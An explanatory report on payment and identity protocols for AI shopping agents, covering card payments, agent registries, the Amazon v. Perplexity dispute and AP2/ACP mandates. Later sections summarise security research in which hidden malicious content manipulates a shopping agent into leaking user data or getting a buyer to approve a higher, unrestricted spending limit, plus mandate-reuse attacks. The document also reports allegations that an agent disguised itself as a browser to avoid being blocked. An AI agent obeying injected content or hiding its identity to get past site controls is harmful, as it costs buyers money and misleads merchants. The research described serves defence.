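# Payment and identity protocols for AI shopping agents: Visa, Mastercard, Google, OpenAI and Stripe

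## How online card payments work and what shopping agents change

A shopping agent is AI software that searches for products, fills a basket and may pay on a person's behalf. In 2025 the card networks Visa and Mastercard, the AI firms Google and OpenAI, and the payment company Stripe published protocols for these purchases. A protocol is a set of shared formats and rules that lets one company's software act on a message from another's. The protocols overlap only partly, and the companies often support each other's work. All of the protocols build on card payments, which developed when the buyer was always a person.

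### An ordinary purchase

A woman buys running shoes for £80 from a small online shop. She types in her card number, expiry date, security code and billing address, and clicks "pay".

The shop, like many merchants, has already run software that looks for automated visitors, because bots buy up scarce stock and try out stolen card numbers. Her details now go to the shop's payment processor, a company such as Stripe or Adyen that handles card payments for merchants. The processor confirms that the card is active and passes the request on. It is either an acquirer or works with one. Acquirers are the banks and other firms that the card networks license to take payments for merchants, and an acquirer that signs up a merchant takes responsibility for the risk of letting it into the system, according to the UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025).

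The card network carries the request to the issuer, the bank that gave the woman her card. The network also writes the rules that issuers and acquirers must accept to take part. It typically has no contract with the buyer or the shop, so its rules apply to them only through their banks and processors.

The issuer receives the card number, expiry date, address, security code and amount, compares them with its records, and approves or declines the payment. Since nobody has seen the physical card, the issuer may want more proof that the buyer is the cardholder. 3-D Secure provides this check. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, says its purpose is to prevent fraud in payments where the card is not present. For the buyer, it usually means a prompt in her banking app or a one-time code. The issuer's decision then travels back along the same route, and the money follows, typically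 within one to three days.

For each purchase, the acquirer also pays an "interchange" fee to the issuer and further fees to the network, then recovers both from the merchant. American Express' *How Does Credit Card Processing Work?* puts the processing company's cut at 1.5% to 3.5% of the price.

### Payment tokens and chargebacks

A thief who copies a card number from a shop's database may be able to spend with it elsewhere. Payment tokens reduce this risk by replacing the card number with a substitute that works only within set limits. EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation* (2024) explains that a token can be limited to one device, one merchant or one type of use. If a cardholder loses a phone with a token on it, the bank can delete that token and issue another to the new phone, and the plastic card stays valid.

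Card networks route tokens as they route card numbers, so the merchant is paid without seeing the real number. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS apply to EMVCo Payment Tokens?* adds that, to be safe, a token needs a code that changes with each payment or some other control that the system enforces at the time of purchase. A token with no enforced limits would be little safer than a card number.

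Tokens guard against theft, while chargebacks deal with purchases that have already gone wrong. If the shoes never arrive, or the woman does not recognise the payment, she can ask her issuer to reverse it. Visa's *Merchant dispute resolution best practices* (2019) says the issuer sends the dispute to the merchant's processor, which forwards it to the merchant, who either accepts it and pays or contests it with documents. Visa's *Dispute resolution* warns merchants that they can lose both the money and the goods, and also bear handling costs. Merchants therefore have good reason to keep evidence that the right person placed the order.

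### The same purchase with an agent

Now suppose the woman tells a shopping agent to find size 6 trail shoes for under £90, delivered by Friday, and then goes to work.

A shopping agent may never reach the checkout, because shops use filters to block automated visitors. When Visa (2025) launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, it said one problem for merchants was that bot detection systems block legitimate agents by mistake. It also cited Adobe data showing that AI-driven traffic to US retail sites had grown by more than 4,700% in a year, though the number of shoppers is hard to judge without the starting figure. Merchants cannot simply turn the filters off, because that would also let in card thieves.

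Suppose the agent gets through and submits the order. According to the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), existing payment systems are built on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, which is not true here. The shop can tell from its records that some software sent a form with valid card details, but not whether the woman wanted these shoes or whether the agent misread her request.

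The issuer can't easily spot the mistake either. It receives the same fields as before, and none of them has room for "trail", "size 6" or "by Friday", so an £89 payment for road shoes in size 7 looks as normal as one for the right pair. The issuer could ask the woman to confirm through 3-D Secure, but that would interrupt her at work, and she would see only the amount and the shop's name, not the shoes.

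When the wrong pair arrives, she disputes the payment. No thief used her card, the shop sent what the order specified, and the issuer approved a valid request. The agent most likely made the mistake, but the standard card model does not include the agent provider, the company that runs the agent.

An agent that holds a card number can already pay with it. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group best known for replacing passwords with passkeys, has warned that users may have to share their credentials with agents because they have no better option. But the information that normally accompanies a payment is missing, which leads to disputes over which agent is paying, what the buyer allowed, and who pays for a mistake.

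Google's AP2 documentation divides the problem slightly differently, into authorization (did the user give the agent authority for this purchase?), authenticity (does the agent's request reflect what the user wanted?) and accountability. Authorization and authenticity both concern what the user allowed. The documentation does not list identifying the agent, the main purpose of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, as a separate category.

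### The protocols and where they compete

| Protocol | Sponsor | Launch | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | 29 April 2025 | Which agent is this? (also: what did the buyer allow?) |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Visa | 30 April 2025 | What did the buyer allow? |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | 16 September 2025 | What did the buyer allow? |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | 29 September 2025 | What did the buyer allow? (chiefly a format for placing orders) |
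| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, with Cloudflare | 14 October 2025 | Which agent is this? |

Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce are commercial programmes that agent providers join, so the word "protocol" fits them only loosely. Mastercard (2025) requires agents to register and pass verification, gives them special payment tokens, and makes their transactions recognisable to issuers and merchants. Visa's *Find and Buy with AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a token replaces the card details and the buyer sets spending limits. The two programmes compete directly, continuing the long-standing rivalry between the networks.

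The other three are published specifications. The Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent sign its messages to a merchant, so the merchant can tell it from a rogue bot. AP2 defines mandates, which are signed records of what the buyer authorised. ACP governs the order itself. In the version that OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced, the buyer confirms a purchase in the chat and ChatGPT sends the order to the merchant's system. The merchant accepts or declines the order. If it accepts, it charges the buyer through its usual processor and handles delivery and returns. Stripe describes the payment token as valid for one merchant and one basket total.

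A single purchase could in principle use several of these at once, with a Visa token for the payment, ACP for the order, and the Trusted Agent Protocol to get the agent past the bot filter. AP2 and ACP come closest to competing, since both offer a way to pass on the buyer's permission to pay. Google, which backs AP2, and OpenAI, which backs ACP, also compete to provide the agent that people shop with.

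Several of these companies support or collaborate on one another's protocols. Mastercard was among more than 60 companies that pledged support for AP2 at its launch, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported, alongside PayPal, American Express and Coinbase. Visa was not on Google's initial list, according to Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*. Yet Visa had named OpenAI and Stripe as collaborators on Intelligent Commerce five months before those two released ACP. Stripe was later among the early partners that gave Visa feedback on the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa promised would complement ACP.

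The ties grew closer in 2026. In April Visa released Intelligent Commerce Connect, a connection service it described as neutral between networks and protocols (Visa, 2026). Later that month Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a record of the buyer's instructions that it had developed with Google. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning both contributions into a common specification. Google and OpenAI staff help chair a related group on how agents authenticate themselves. On 10 June, Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership to bring Visa payments to OpenAI's agents. According to PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026), it combines Visa tokens with spending limits, merchant category restrictions or required approvals.

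By October 2026 the trade press had largely stopped describing a standards war. PYMNTS told merchants in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) that a "protocol stack" was forming for agentic commerce and that there would probably be no single winner. The companies' support for one another's protocols fits that view, but companies that share a stack can still compete over how much each earns from each layer.

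### Why a standard is worth controlling

In September 2026 Phil Bruno, chief strategy and growth officer at the payments company ACI Worldwide, told Fortune that the contest was "a land grab for infrastructure standards" (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). He argued that whoever sets the standards can keep the commerce in their own environment "for decades to come".

The card networks' history gives the remark some support. Over 95% of transactions on UK-issued cards run through Mastercard or Visa, and the Payment Systems Regulator found that merchants have no real choice but to accept them. Between 2017 and 2023, the average core fees the networks charge acquirers rose by at least 25% in real terms, relative to transaction value. The regulator found little evidence that the fee rises followed costs, but it lacked reliable UK cost data and could not say how much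 of the increase higher costs might explain. Mastercard and Visa broadly rejected its findings and described the market as competitive. By July 2026, the regulator was issuing two formal directions to the companies.

Digital wallets such as Apple Pay also added a layer between buyer and merchant. The regulator found that they took a "card friendly" approach, and payments continued to run over the card networks, although wallets could have moved shoppers to other methods. Agents could still do so, since software can pay by any method its provider supports. The first version of AP2 covers cards, and its developers plan to add instant bank transfers and digital currencies. Visa and Mastercard have a strong incentive to make cards the easy choice before those options are added.

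The AI firms and Stripe have their own commercial interests in these protocols. OpenAI launched ACP when ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and it charged merchants a small fee on each completed purchase. Stripe called this an entirely new revenue model for OpenAI. Merchants that use another processor can take part through Stripe's token service, which gives Stripe a role in sales it does not process, although ACP also allows a route without that service. Google gave its protocol away, but Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, observed that the gift helps keep Google embedded in the market.

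The case for shared standards still has merit. Stripe is clearly right that merchants cannot maintain a separate connection to every agent, and small shops would suffer most if each agent required a different one.

### How many people want this

The FIDO Alliance cites analysts who estimate that agent-driven commerce could be worth up to $5 trillion worldwide by 2030. However, in an ACI-commissioned survey of more than 3,300 US and UK consumers, only 7% of fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without their approval, even under conditions they had set in advance (Vartabedian, 2026, *Consumers trust AI to advise, but don't consent to it purchasing*). Price-drop alerts and comparisons between retailers were the most popular features, at 35% each.

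ACI sells payment software and would gain if merchants spent money on winning shoppers' trust, but other firms' surveys found similar reluctance. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of the consumers it asked were uncomfortable with an agent paying on its own, even within spending limits and rules they had chosen. In a small Gartner survey of 322 Americans (2026), only 31% would let AI even narrow down their choices of household supplies.

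Chain Store Age reported a survey by the marketing company Quad in which 39% of Americans trusted AI agents to make everyday purchases for them. The wording of the question matters, because trusting an agent to buy groceries is a smaller step than letting it buy clothes the shopper hasn't seen. Even for everyday purchases, only a minority trusted agents.

ACP, as OpenAI first released it, suited these cautious buyers because the user confirmed each step. The sponsors have since moved towards letting agents buy things while the user is away. Google added support for this to AP2 in April 2026, such as when an agent buys tickets the moment they go on sale. In September, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that an agent can use without asking for approval before each purchase, although the cardholder can still choose to require it.

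## Identifying the agent and deciding who keeps the register

A shop that receives an order from a shopping agent needs to know which agent sent it. The agent's identity is separate from its provider's, since one company can run several agents, and from the buyer's, since one agent can shop for millions of people. Identifying the agent doesn't guarantee that it will act correctly, and it could still order the wrong item.

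Payment companies use the term "know your agent" (KYA) for identifying and vetting an agent and its provider before the agent may transact. The name comes from the "know your customer" checks that banks run on new account holders. Visa and Mastercard have each built a KYA system using the same web technology.

### How the Trusted Agent Protocol works

Visa first approves the agent and lists its public key in a directory. The provider keeps the matching private key secret, and the agent uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check those signatures with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce them.

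When the approved agent visits the shoe shop, it attaches a signature to its web request in the format of RFC 9421, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Web Bot Auth, a proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, sets out how bots and agents should use that format to identify themselves. In an example from Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, the signature covers the site's address and the path of the page, and expires an hour after it is created. It comes with an identifier for the agent's key, a nonce (a value the agent may use only once), and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

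The shop can check the signature itself or leave that to its content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare whose servers stand between a website and its visitors. Cloudflare looks up the key in the directory and checks that the signature hasn't expired, that it hasn't recently seen the nonce, and that the protocol allows the tag. Then it rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed and uses the public key to check the signature against it.

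If a thief copies the request and sends it to the same shop again, the shop can detect the copy because the nonce repeats. The copy won't work at another shop either, because the signature covers the first shop's address. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the signature also ties the request to the exact page the agent is using.

The agent can send three kinds of data along with its signature. "Agent intent" shows that a trusted agent is seeking details of a particular product or trying to buy it. "Consumer recognition" shows the shop whether the buyer already has an account there, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. If the buyer consents, it can include her email address, phone number or loyalty number, so the shoe shop could recognize a regular customer. Payment information is optional and might be a reference to a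 card the shop has on file. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes further signatures for the consumer and payment data.

The signature on a request is made with the agent's key, so it proves only that the agent sent the request. Visa claims that a merchant can also use the protocol to verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". But the merchant still has to rely on the agent's claim to have that permission, and on Visa's judgement in approving the agent. AP2's mandates, which the user can sign, are an attempt to provide better proof of permission.

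### How Mastercard's system differs

Mastercard also uses Web Bot Auth to let shops recognise the agents it has registered. The main difference from Visa is that Mastercard's Agent Pay builds the agent's identity into the payment. Each registered agent pays with "agentic tokens", payment tokens that let Mastercard trace a transaction to the agent that made it. Visa uses the Trusted Agent Protocol for recognition and handles tokens separately, through Intelligent Commerce.

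Mastercard's design works for shops that have done nothing to prepare for agents. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) explains that the agent can type a "Dynamic Token Verification Code", an agentic token formatted to fit the usual card fields, into an ordinary checkout form. The shop needs no new code because the content delivery network has already checked the agent's signature. Shops that want a closer connection can also receive the contents of the basket, the buyer's spending limit and how long her permission lasts.

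Visa and Mastercard therefore compete over whose approval counts, rather than over how an agent signs its requests. American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth. Visa and Mastercard each host a directory of the agents they have registered. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let a site owner admit every agent registered with either network, past the site's other bot defences. Many shops would probably turn it on without ever looking at the directories, and that would give the companies that keep them a good deal of power.

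### Does somebody have to vet the agents?

The argument for KYA starts from the claim that shops must let some bots in or lose the sales they bring. The signs usually used to recognise a bot are easy to fake, but a signature from a vetted agent is not, so somebody has to vet the agents.

Visa's *From bot to buyer* warns that merchants must be able to trust and understand agents "or agentic commerce will not happen". Visa would lose business without agentic commerce, but a shop might not. Surveys suggest that few shoppers yet want an agent to buy things unsupervised, so a shop that turns agents away may lose few sales for now. A small shop has more reason to worry than a large one, since an agent that can't get in will buy elsewhere.

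The claim about fakery is hard to dispute. Websites have traditionally recognised bots by their IP address and user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or bot names itself. Lohe and Allen point out that bots can spoof both. A card thief can simply type the name of a legitimate shopping agent into their own bot's user-agent string.

Signatures are much better, but they depend on the provider keeping its private key safe. A thief who steals the key can sign as the agent until the matching public key is removed from the register, and perhaps a little longer, because Cloudflare keeps copies of keys it has already fetched. A fraudster could also give a stolen card number to a legitimate agent. The signature would still be valid, and the shop couldn't tell from it that the card was stolen.

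The last step is the weakest. Web Bot Auth gives an agent a stable identifier whether or not anyone has vetted it, so a shop could watch each agent's behavior and decide for itself which ones to admit. Amazon could do this, but the shoe shop almost certainly could not, and a new agent would have no record to judge. These are good reasons for someone to vet agents on behalf of small merchants, but they don't show that a card network must do it or that there should be only one register.

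Vetting would not stop an approved agent from making mistakes either. OODA Loop's *Ant International partners with Visa, Mastercard on developing AI payments* summarises a CNBC interview in which Jiang-Ming Yang, chief innovation officer of the payments company Ant International, raised agents' potential to hallucinate, or make things up. Ant's own KYA system adds an "Agent Trust Rating", which determines whether an agent is trustworthy and controls how much it may do on its own, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*. The rating deals with conduct as well as identity, and it also gives the company that sets it more control over other firms' agents.

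A register could also exclude people who run their own agents. Someone running an open-source agent on a home computer can produce a valid signature, but a shop that admits only agents on Visa's or Mastercard's list will ignore it. Applying to several networks and answering their questions is also harder for a two-person start-up than for a large provider, and a refusal from a major network might put the start-up out of business.

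### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon believes that such an assistant should identify itself to the shop. Shoppers don't usually tell a shop which software they are using, such as a password manager, and it isn't obvious that an AI assistant should be different.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, according to JD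 Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

Amazon had a helpful precedent in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords with that company. No court had applied that approach to AI agents before this dispute, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever its customers had permitted.

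According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity replied that the only people accessing Amazon's servers were Comet's users. The digital-rights group EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and three other organisations supported Perplexity's appeal in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold within days and overturned it on 4 August. It concluded that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity itself accesses Amazon, because the user does so with the help of Perplexity's tool. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

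This was a clear win for Perplexity, but the court did not decide whether agents must identify themselves. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* notes that the court confined its ruling to the facts before it and set no broader principles for AI agents. The facts are still in dispute. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies more on contract law. The contract claims may be stronger. Under the hacking law, Perplexity could argue that the customer was the one using the site, but the customer has also accepted Amazon's conditions of use.

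Amazon doesn't need a court order to block an agent it can detect. The day before it filed the complaint, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and said they should operate openly and respect each business's decision whether to take part.

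KYA helps with only part of that demand. A signature keeps shops from blocking a legitimate agent by mistake, but it also makes the agent easier to block on purpose. If Comet had signed every request, Amazon could have blocked it quickly. Agents whose users want to shop at stores that don't want agents therefore have a good reason to stay anonymous, and no register can remove that reason.

Amazon has a reasonable claim to know when software is operating an account that holds saved cards and addresses. Its claim to block every agent it dislikes is weaker, particularly because its motives are partly commercial. But if agents have to identify themselves, Amazon also gets the power to exclude them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes a wider fight over who will control the shopping experience and the customer relationship.

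### Who should keep the register?

Writing a standard and keeping a register are separate jobs. For example, the IETF wrote the standard for signing web requests, while Visa and Mastercard decide which agents go in their directories.

The card networks have the best claim to vet agents that pay by card. They can link a cardholder to an agent's transactions, as Lohe and Allen note, and they can stop an agent from paying if it misbehaves. They also have years of experience setting rules for thousands of banks that don't trust one another. Visa extended that role in 2026 by introducing rules for agent providers.

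Their claim is much weaker when an agent is only browsing. An agent comparing the prices of trail shoes has not yet chosen how to pay, and might end up using a bank transfer. If it needs a card network's approval to get past the bot filter, the network gains a say over sales that may never involve a card. That should worry merchants, who already have few alternatives to Visa and Mastercard. Visa has said that enabling agents safely will require an open, industry-wide approach, and has promised to work closely with standards bodies including the IETF. It is also working with Coinbase to make its protocol compatible with x402, a standard for cryptocurrency payments. But these efforts concern message formats, and Visa would still choose which agents to approve.

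An AI firm knows more about its own agent than a card network does. It can see what the buyer asked for and what the agent did, and can correct a fault or switch the agent off. But it is a problem if the firm also has to approve its competitors' agents. Google and OpenAI, for example, would be poor judges of whether to admit each other's agents. Google avoided this problem by making AP2 open to all. According to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, any developer can build an agent for any role in the protocol, on any software framework. This is good for small developers, but a shop can't infer anything about an agent's reliability from its use of AP2.

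An industry group could write rules that rivals are willing to adopt. In April 2026, work on AP2 and Verifiable Intent moved to the FIDO Alliance, which neither Google nor Mastercard owns. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, argues that without coordination, protocols will inevitably diverge in how they represent a buyer's consent. He is probably right, and merchants would bear much of the cost of supporting several versions. However, neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent is a list of approved agents, so the move did not settle who should keep one.

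The Agentic Payments Alliance is at an earlier stage. Rain, which provides infrastructure for payments in stablecoins (digital currencies that usually track the dollar), launched it on 18 August 2026. Rain (2026) counted more than 25 participants, including Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Fiserv. The members run the alliance together and have yet to agree its charter, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Join Rain’s Agentic Commerce Coalition*. They expect to experiment with emerging standards for agents' identity and authorisation, and to lobby on regulation. The alliance might help bring card and stablecoin companies together, but it has not yet produced a standard.

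A public body would have no card fees to protect and no shopping agent to promote. It could publish its criteria and let rejected developers appeal, which would matter a lot to a small firm. But it might be slow to remove a dangerous agent, and each country would probably want its own. An open register, in which any developer could list a key, would be the fairest to people who run agents at home. A shop could use it to recognize a returning agent, but not to decide whether to trust it.

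A more modest effort began on 10 September 2026, when Visa, Mastercard and Ant International started work on a shared KYA framework through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator. The framework is meant to let card networks, digital wallets, agent platforms and online marketplaces recognise trusted agents across payment systems, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Each company will keep its own approval and risk-management processes.

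The best argument for this arrangement is that the companies face different risks. Ant, which works with digital wallets, may have good reasons to refuse an agent that Visa accepts, and a single register would force one company to accept agents that another had wrongly approved. Shared identification could still spare a developer from proving its identity three times. The companies say it could also reduce integration costs and bring new services to market sooner.

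The plan is still vague. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that the three companies will "explore ways" to work towards common principles, and that this work covers payment systems in Singapore. The plan leaves the final decision with the payment companies, so a small developer could pass the common identity check and still be refused separately by all three.

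## Proving what the buyer allowed

Delegated authority is the permission to buy that a person gives an agent, including any limits on it. A shop can know which agent it is dealing with and still not know whether the agent has this authority. One customer may have asked the agent only to compare prices, while another has told it to buy the first suitable pair of shoes under $120. The agent signs requests for both customers with the same key. Because its authority differs from customer to customer, each purchase has to include proof of that authority.

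For proof of the buyer's permission, ACP relies mainly on a payment token with narrow limits, and AP2 on a signed record of what the buyer agreed to.

### ACP's limited token

Under ACP, the shop keeps control of the checkout. The buyer tells the agent what she wants, and the agent asks the shop to open a checkout session. The shop sends back the basket, the total and the available ways to pay. If she changes the size or the delivery address, the agent passes the change on and the shop returns a new total, so the agent never has to estimate the price. She then accepts the shop's terms. The shop remains the seller of record, so she is buying from the shop, not the agent provider.

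The payment processor issues a token for the purchase. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the token's limits as amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry. If the buyer has agreed to pay the shoe shop $118, the agent shouldn't be able to use the token for a $300 coat.

These limits apply to the payment and only indirectly to the goods. The token is tied to a checkout session, and the shop keeps the record of what that session contains. The agent provider's record of the chat would presumably be the evidence that the buyer accepted those contents. This is about as good as the evidence for an ordinary online order, where the shop relies on its own record that somebody clicked "pay", and it works because the buyer is there to check the basket.

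ACP's first use was Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature that let people buy without leaving the chat. OpenAI reportedly retired the feature in March 2026, about six months after launch. The specification remained, and Jiang and colleagues tested it later that year.

### AP2's mandates

Version 0.2 of AP2, which Google released in April 2026, has two mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. The first version had three mandates, called intent, cart and payment, which many guides still describe.

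Each mandate is either open, which sets limits in advance, or closed, which authorises a single exact purchase. A buyer who is present approves the closed mandates directly. If she will be away, she approves open mandates, and the agent later signs closed ones with its own key.

The merchant also signs the checkout, which lists the goods and the price. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents that would change if anyone altered the price by a cent. Attaching the buyer's permission to a different order would therefore cause a mismatch.

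The buyer gives her approval on a "trusted surface", which must not use a language model. It can be a wallet, her bank's app or a separate part of the agent's own app. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every AI agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent follows hostile instructions hidden in something it reads. AP2 therefore leaves the vetting of agents to others and tries to set limits that hold even when the agent misbehaves.

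Mandates are much more useful when the buyer is away than when she is present. AP2's own specification acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout is often sufficient when she is there.

### Buying the shoes

Suppose a buyer wants one pair of a particular running shoe, in her size, from one named shop, for up to $120. She doesn't want the agent to ask her again.

The agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate names the shop, lists the product codes of acceptable shoes and sets the quantity at one. The Payment Mandate names the same shop as the payee and sets a maximum of 12,000, because AP2 counts in cents. It also contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which links the two. The agent adds an expiry time to both, along with its public key so that no other agent can use them. The trusted surface shows her the contents, she confirms with a fingerprint, and the surface produces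 the signed mandates.

Later, the agent fills a basket. The shop signs a checkout for the shoes at $118 with free delivery. The agent puts the hash of that checkout into two closed mandates and signs them. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the wallet or other service that holds her card details. If the mandates pass its checks, the credential provider returns a payment token, and the agent gives the shop this token along with the Checkout Mandates.

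| Party | What it checks | At $118 | At $125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Signatures, amount, currency and payee | Releases a payment token | Returns a signed error and no token |
| Shop | Signatures, product code, quantity, its own place on the list of allowed shops, and the hash of its latest checkout | Accepts the order | Receives no token, so cannot charge her |
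| Payment processor | Whether the token and its mandates belong to this checkout | Takes the payment and signs a receipt | Has nothing to process |

The $125 might be the same $118 shoes plus $7 for delivery. The Payment Mandate's limit applies to the whole amount, so the credential provider must still refuse. The buyer might well have been happy to pay the extra $5. AP2's *Flow Examples* lets the shop or the credential provider return an "unresolved constraint" error, after which she can approve the exact order herself. But AP2's *Agent Authorization* also defines an error that ends the attempt when a mandate doesn't cover the purchase, and it isn't obvious which error an order $5 over the limit should get.

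The shop's own checks would not have stopped the sale at $125, because AP2's *Checkout Mandate* specification defines limits on shops and products but not on price. This helps the buyer, since a shop that knew she would pay up to $120 might charge her that instead of $118.

Developers need to be careful with the units, because AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification defines the maximum as a whole number of cents but gives it as 100.50 in one example. If the agent wrote a $120 limit as 120, the credential provider would read it as $1.20 and refuse the shoe purchase. A credential provider that read the correct value, 12,000, as dollars would raise the limit to $12,000.

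The rule against buying twice also looks too weak. Two separate orders at $118 would each fall within the limit. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the first. (Buyers who want repeat purchases can allow them, with a total budget.) But only the shopping agent, the least trusted party in AP2, is required to enforce this rule. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject a repeat but don't have to. AP2 suggests guarding the agent's key with ordinary code with no language model. That would help, but requiring the credential provider to check as well would be safer.

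Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has much the same purpose as a mandate. Google helped develop it, so it does not seem to be a rival to AP2. If the FIDO Alliance succeeds in combining the two, shops may eventually need to support only one format.

### Does a valid signature show what she wanted?

AP2's documentation overstates what it can prove when it promises "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user", meaning proof that the user can't later disown. A valid signature shows only that someone with a particular key approved particular data. Someone else may have used the key, or the data may not match what the user wanted.

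The key that signs a mandate may not belong to the buyer. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, a body outside the agent, such as her bank, issues her a digital credential, which she uses to approve the mandate. In the other, the agent provider obtains her consent and signs for her. The second is simpler to set up, but the signature proves only that the provider vouches for her consent, which is little use if her dispute is with the provider. AP2 also lets one company play several or all of the roles, so the company that drafted her mandate could also display, sign and check it.

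The mandate also contains the agent's translation of her request, and AP2 doesn't cover how the agent arrives at it. She asked for running shoes in her size, and the agent turned that into a list of product codes. If it picked the wrong code and she didn't notice, the wrong shoes at $118 would pass every check in the table.

She could easily miss such a mistake. AP2's example is a women's size 9 sneaker, and the size appears in the open mandate's product code but not in the product's title. If a trusted surface showed only the title, she would be approving a size she couldn't see.

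When a request has no standard field, developers can define a new limit, such as delivery by Friday, but a company that doesn't recognise the limit must treat it as failed. This keeps unusual requests safe but may make them hard to fulfil.

### What the security researchers found

Researchers found problems in the first version of AP2 within months of its release. Debi and colleagues showed that malicious content could change how a shopping agent ranked products and make it leak user data, despite the signed mandates. Lan and colleagues found that attackers could reuse mandates or attach them to a different transaction without detection. Version 0.2 added defences against this kind of reuse.

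*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to the new version across five ways of deploying it, ranging from a single agent on each side to a marketplace that represents many sellers. It rates eight of the threats as high risk in at least one of the five deployments.

For the buyer, the most important of the eight is manipulation of the agent before anyone signs anything. In the researchers' demonstration, a buyer asks for a camera costing no more than $50 but ends up approving a mandate for up to $80 with no restriction on who receives the money. The merchant charges $80, and all the signatures are valid.

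The trusted surface did show her the $80 limit, with a plausible explanation. The demonstration assumes she accepts the explanation. Real buyers might be more suspicious, but I wouldn't count on it, because people click through consent screens so quickly.

Aviv and colleagues propose several repairs. The trusted surface should display the exact maximum, point out when the mandate names no payee, and reject a maximum above the limit the buyer gave. Nothing a merchant writes should count as a reason to raise that limit. Fixed code, not a language model's prompt, should determine when the agent has to go back to the buyer. Their other repairs include accepting information about fraud risk only if an authorised party has signed it, and preventing agents from falling back to the older version of AP2.

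The risk ratings need some care because they are for a deployment with no defences of its own. The manipulation threat scored 7.2 out of 10, where 7 counts as high. Eight other experts who applied the same scoring rules reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, so the ratings don't just reflect one person's judgment. The researchers built their own testbed because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. They showed that the attacks can work within AP2, but not whether a bank's existing fraud controls would catch them.

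Jiang and colleagues looked for a different kind of flaw, a sequence of permitted steps that breaks a security rule. They built formal models of AP2, ACP, the cryptocurrency standard x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol, which comes from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo. They then searched the models with a program called Tamarin. Of their 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the method. The other 40 were new findings, including ten in AP2 and five in ACP.

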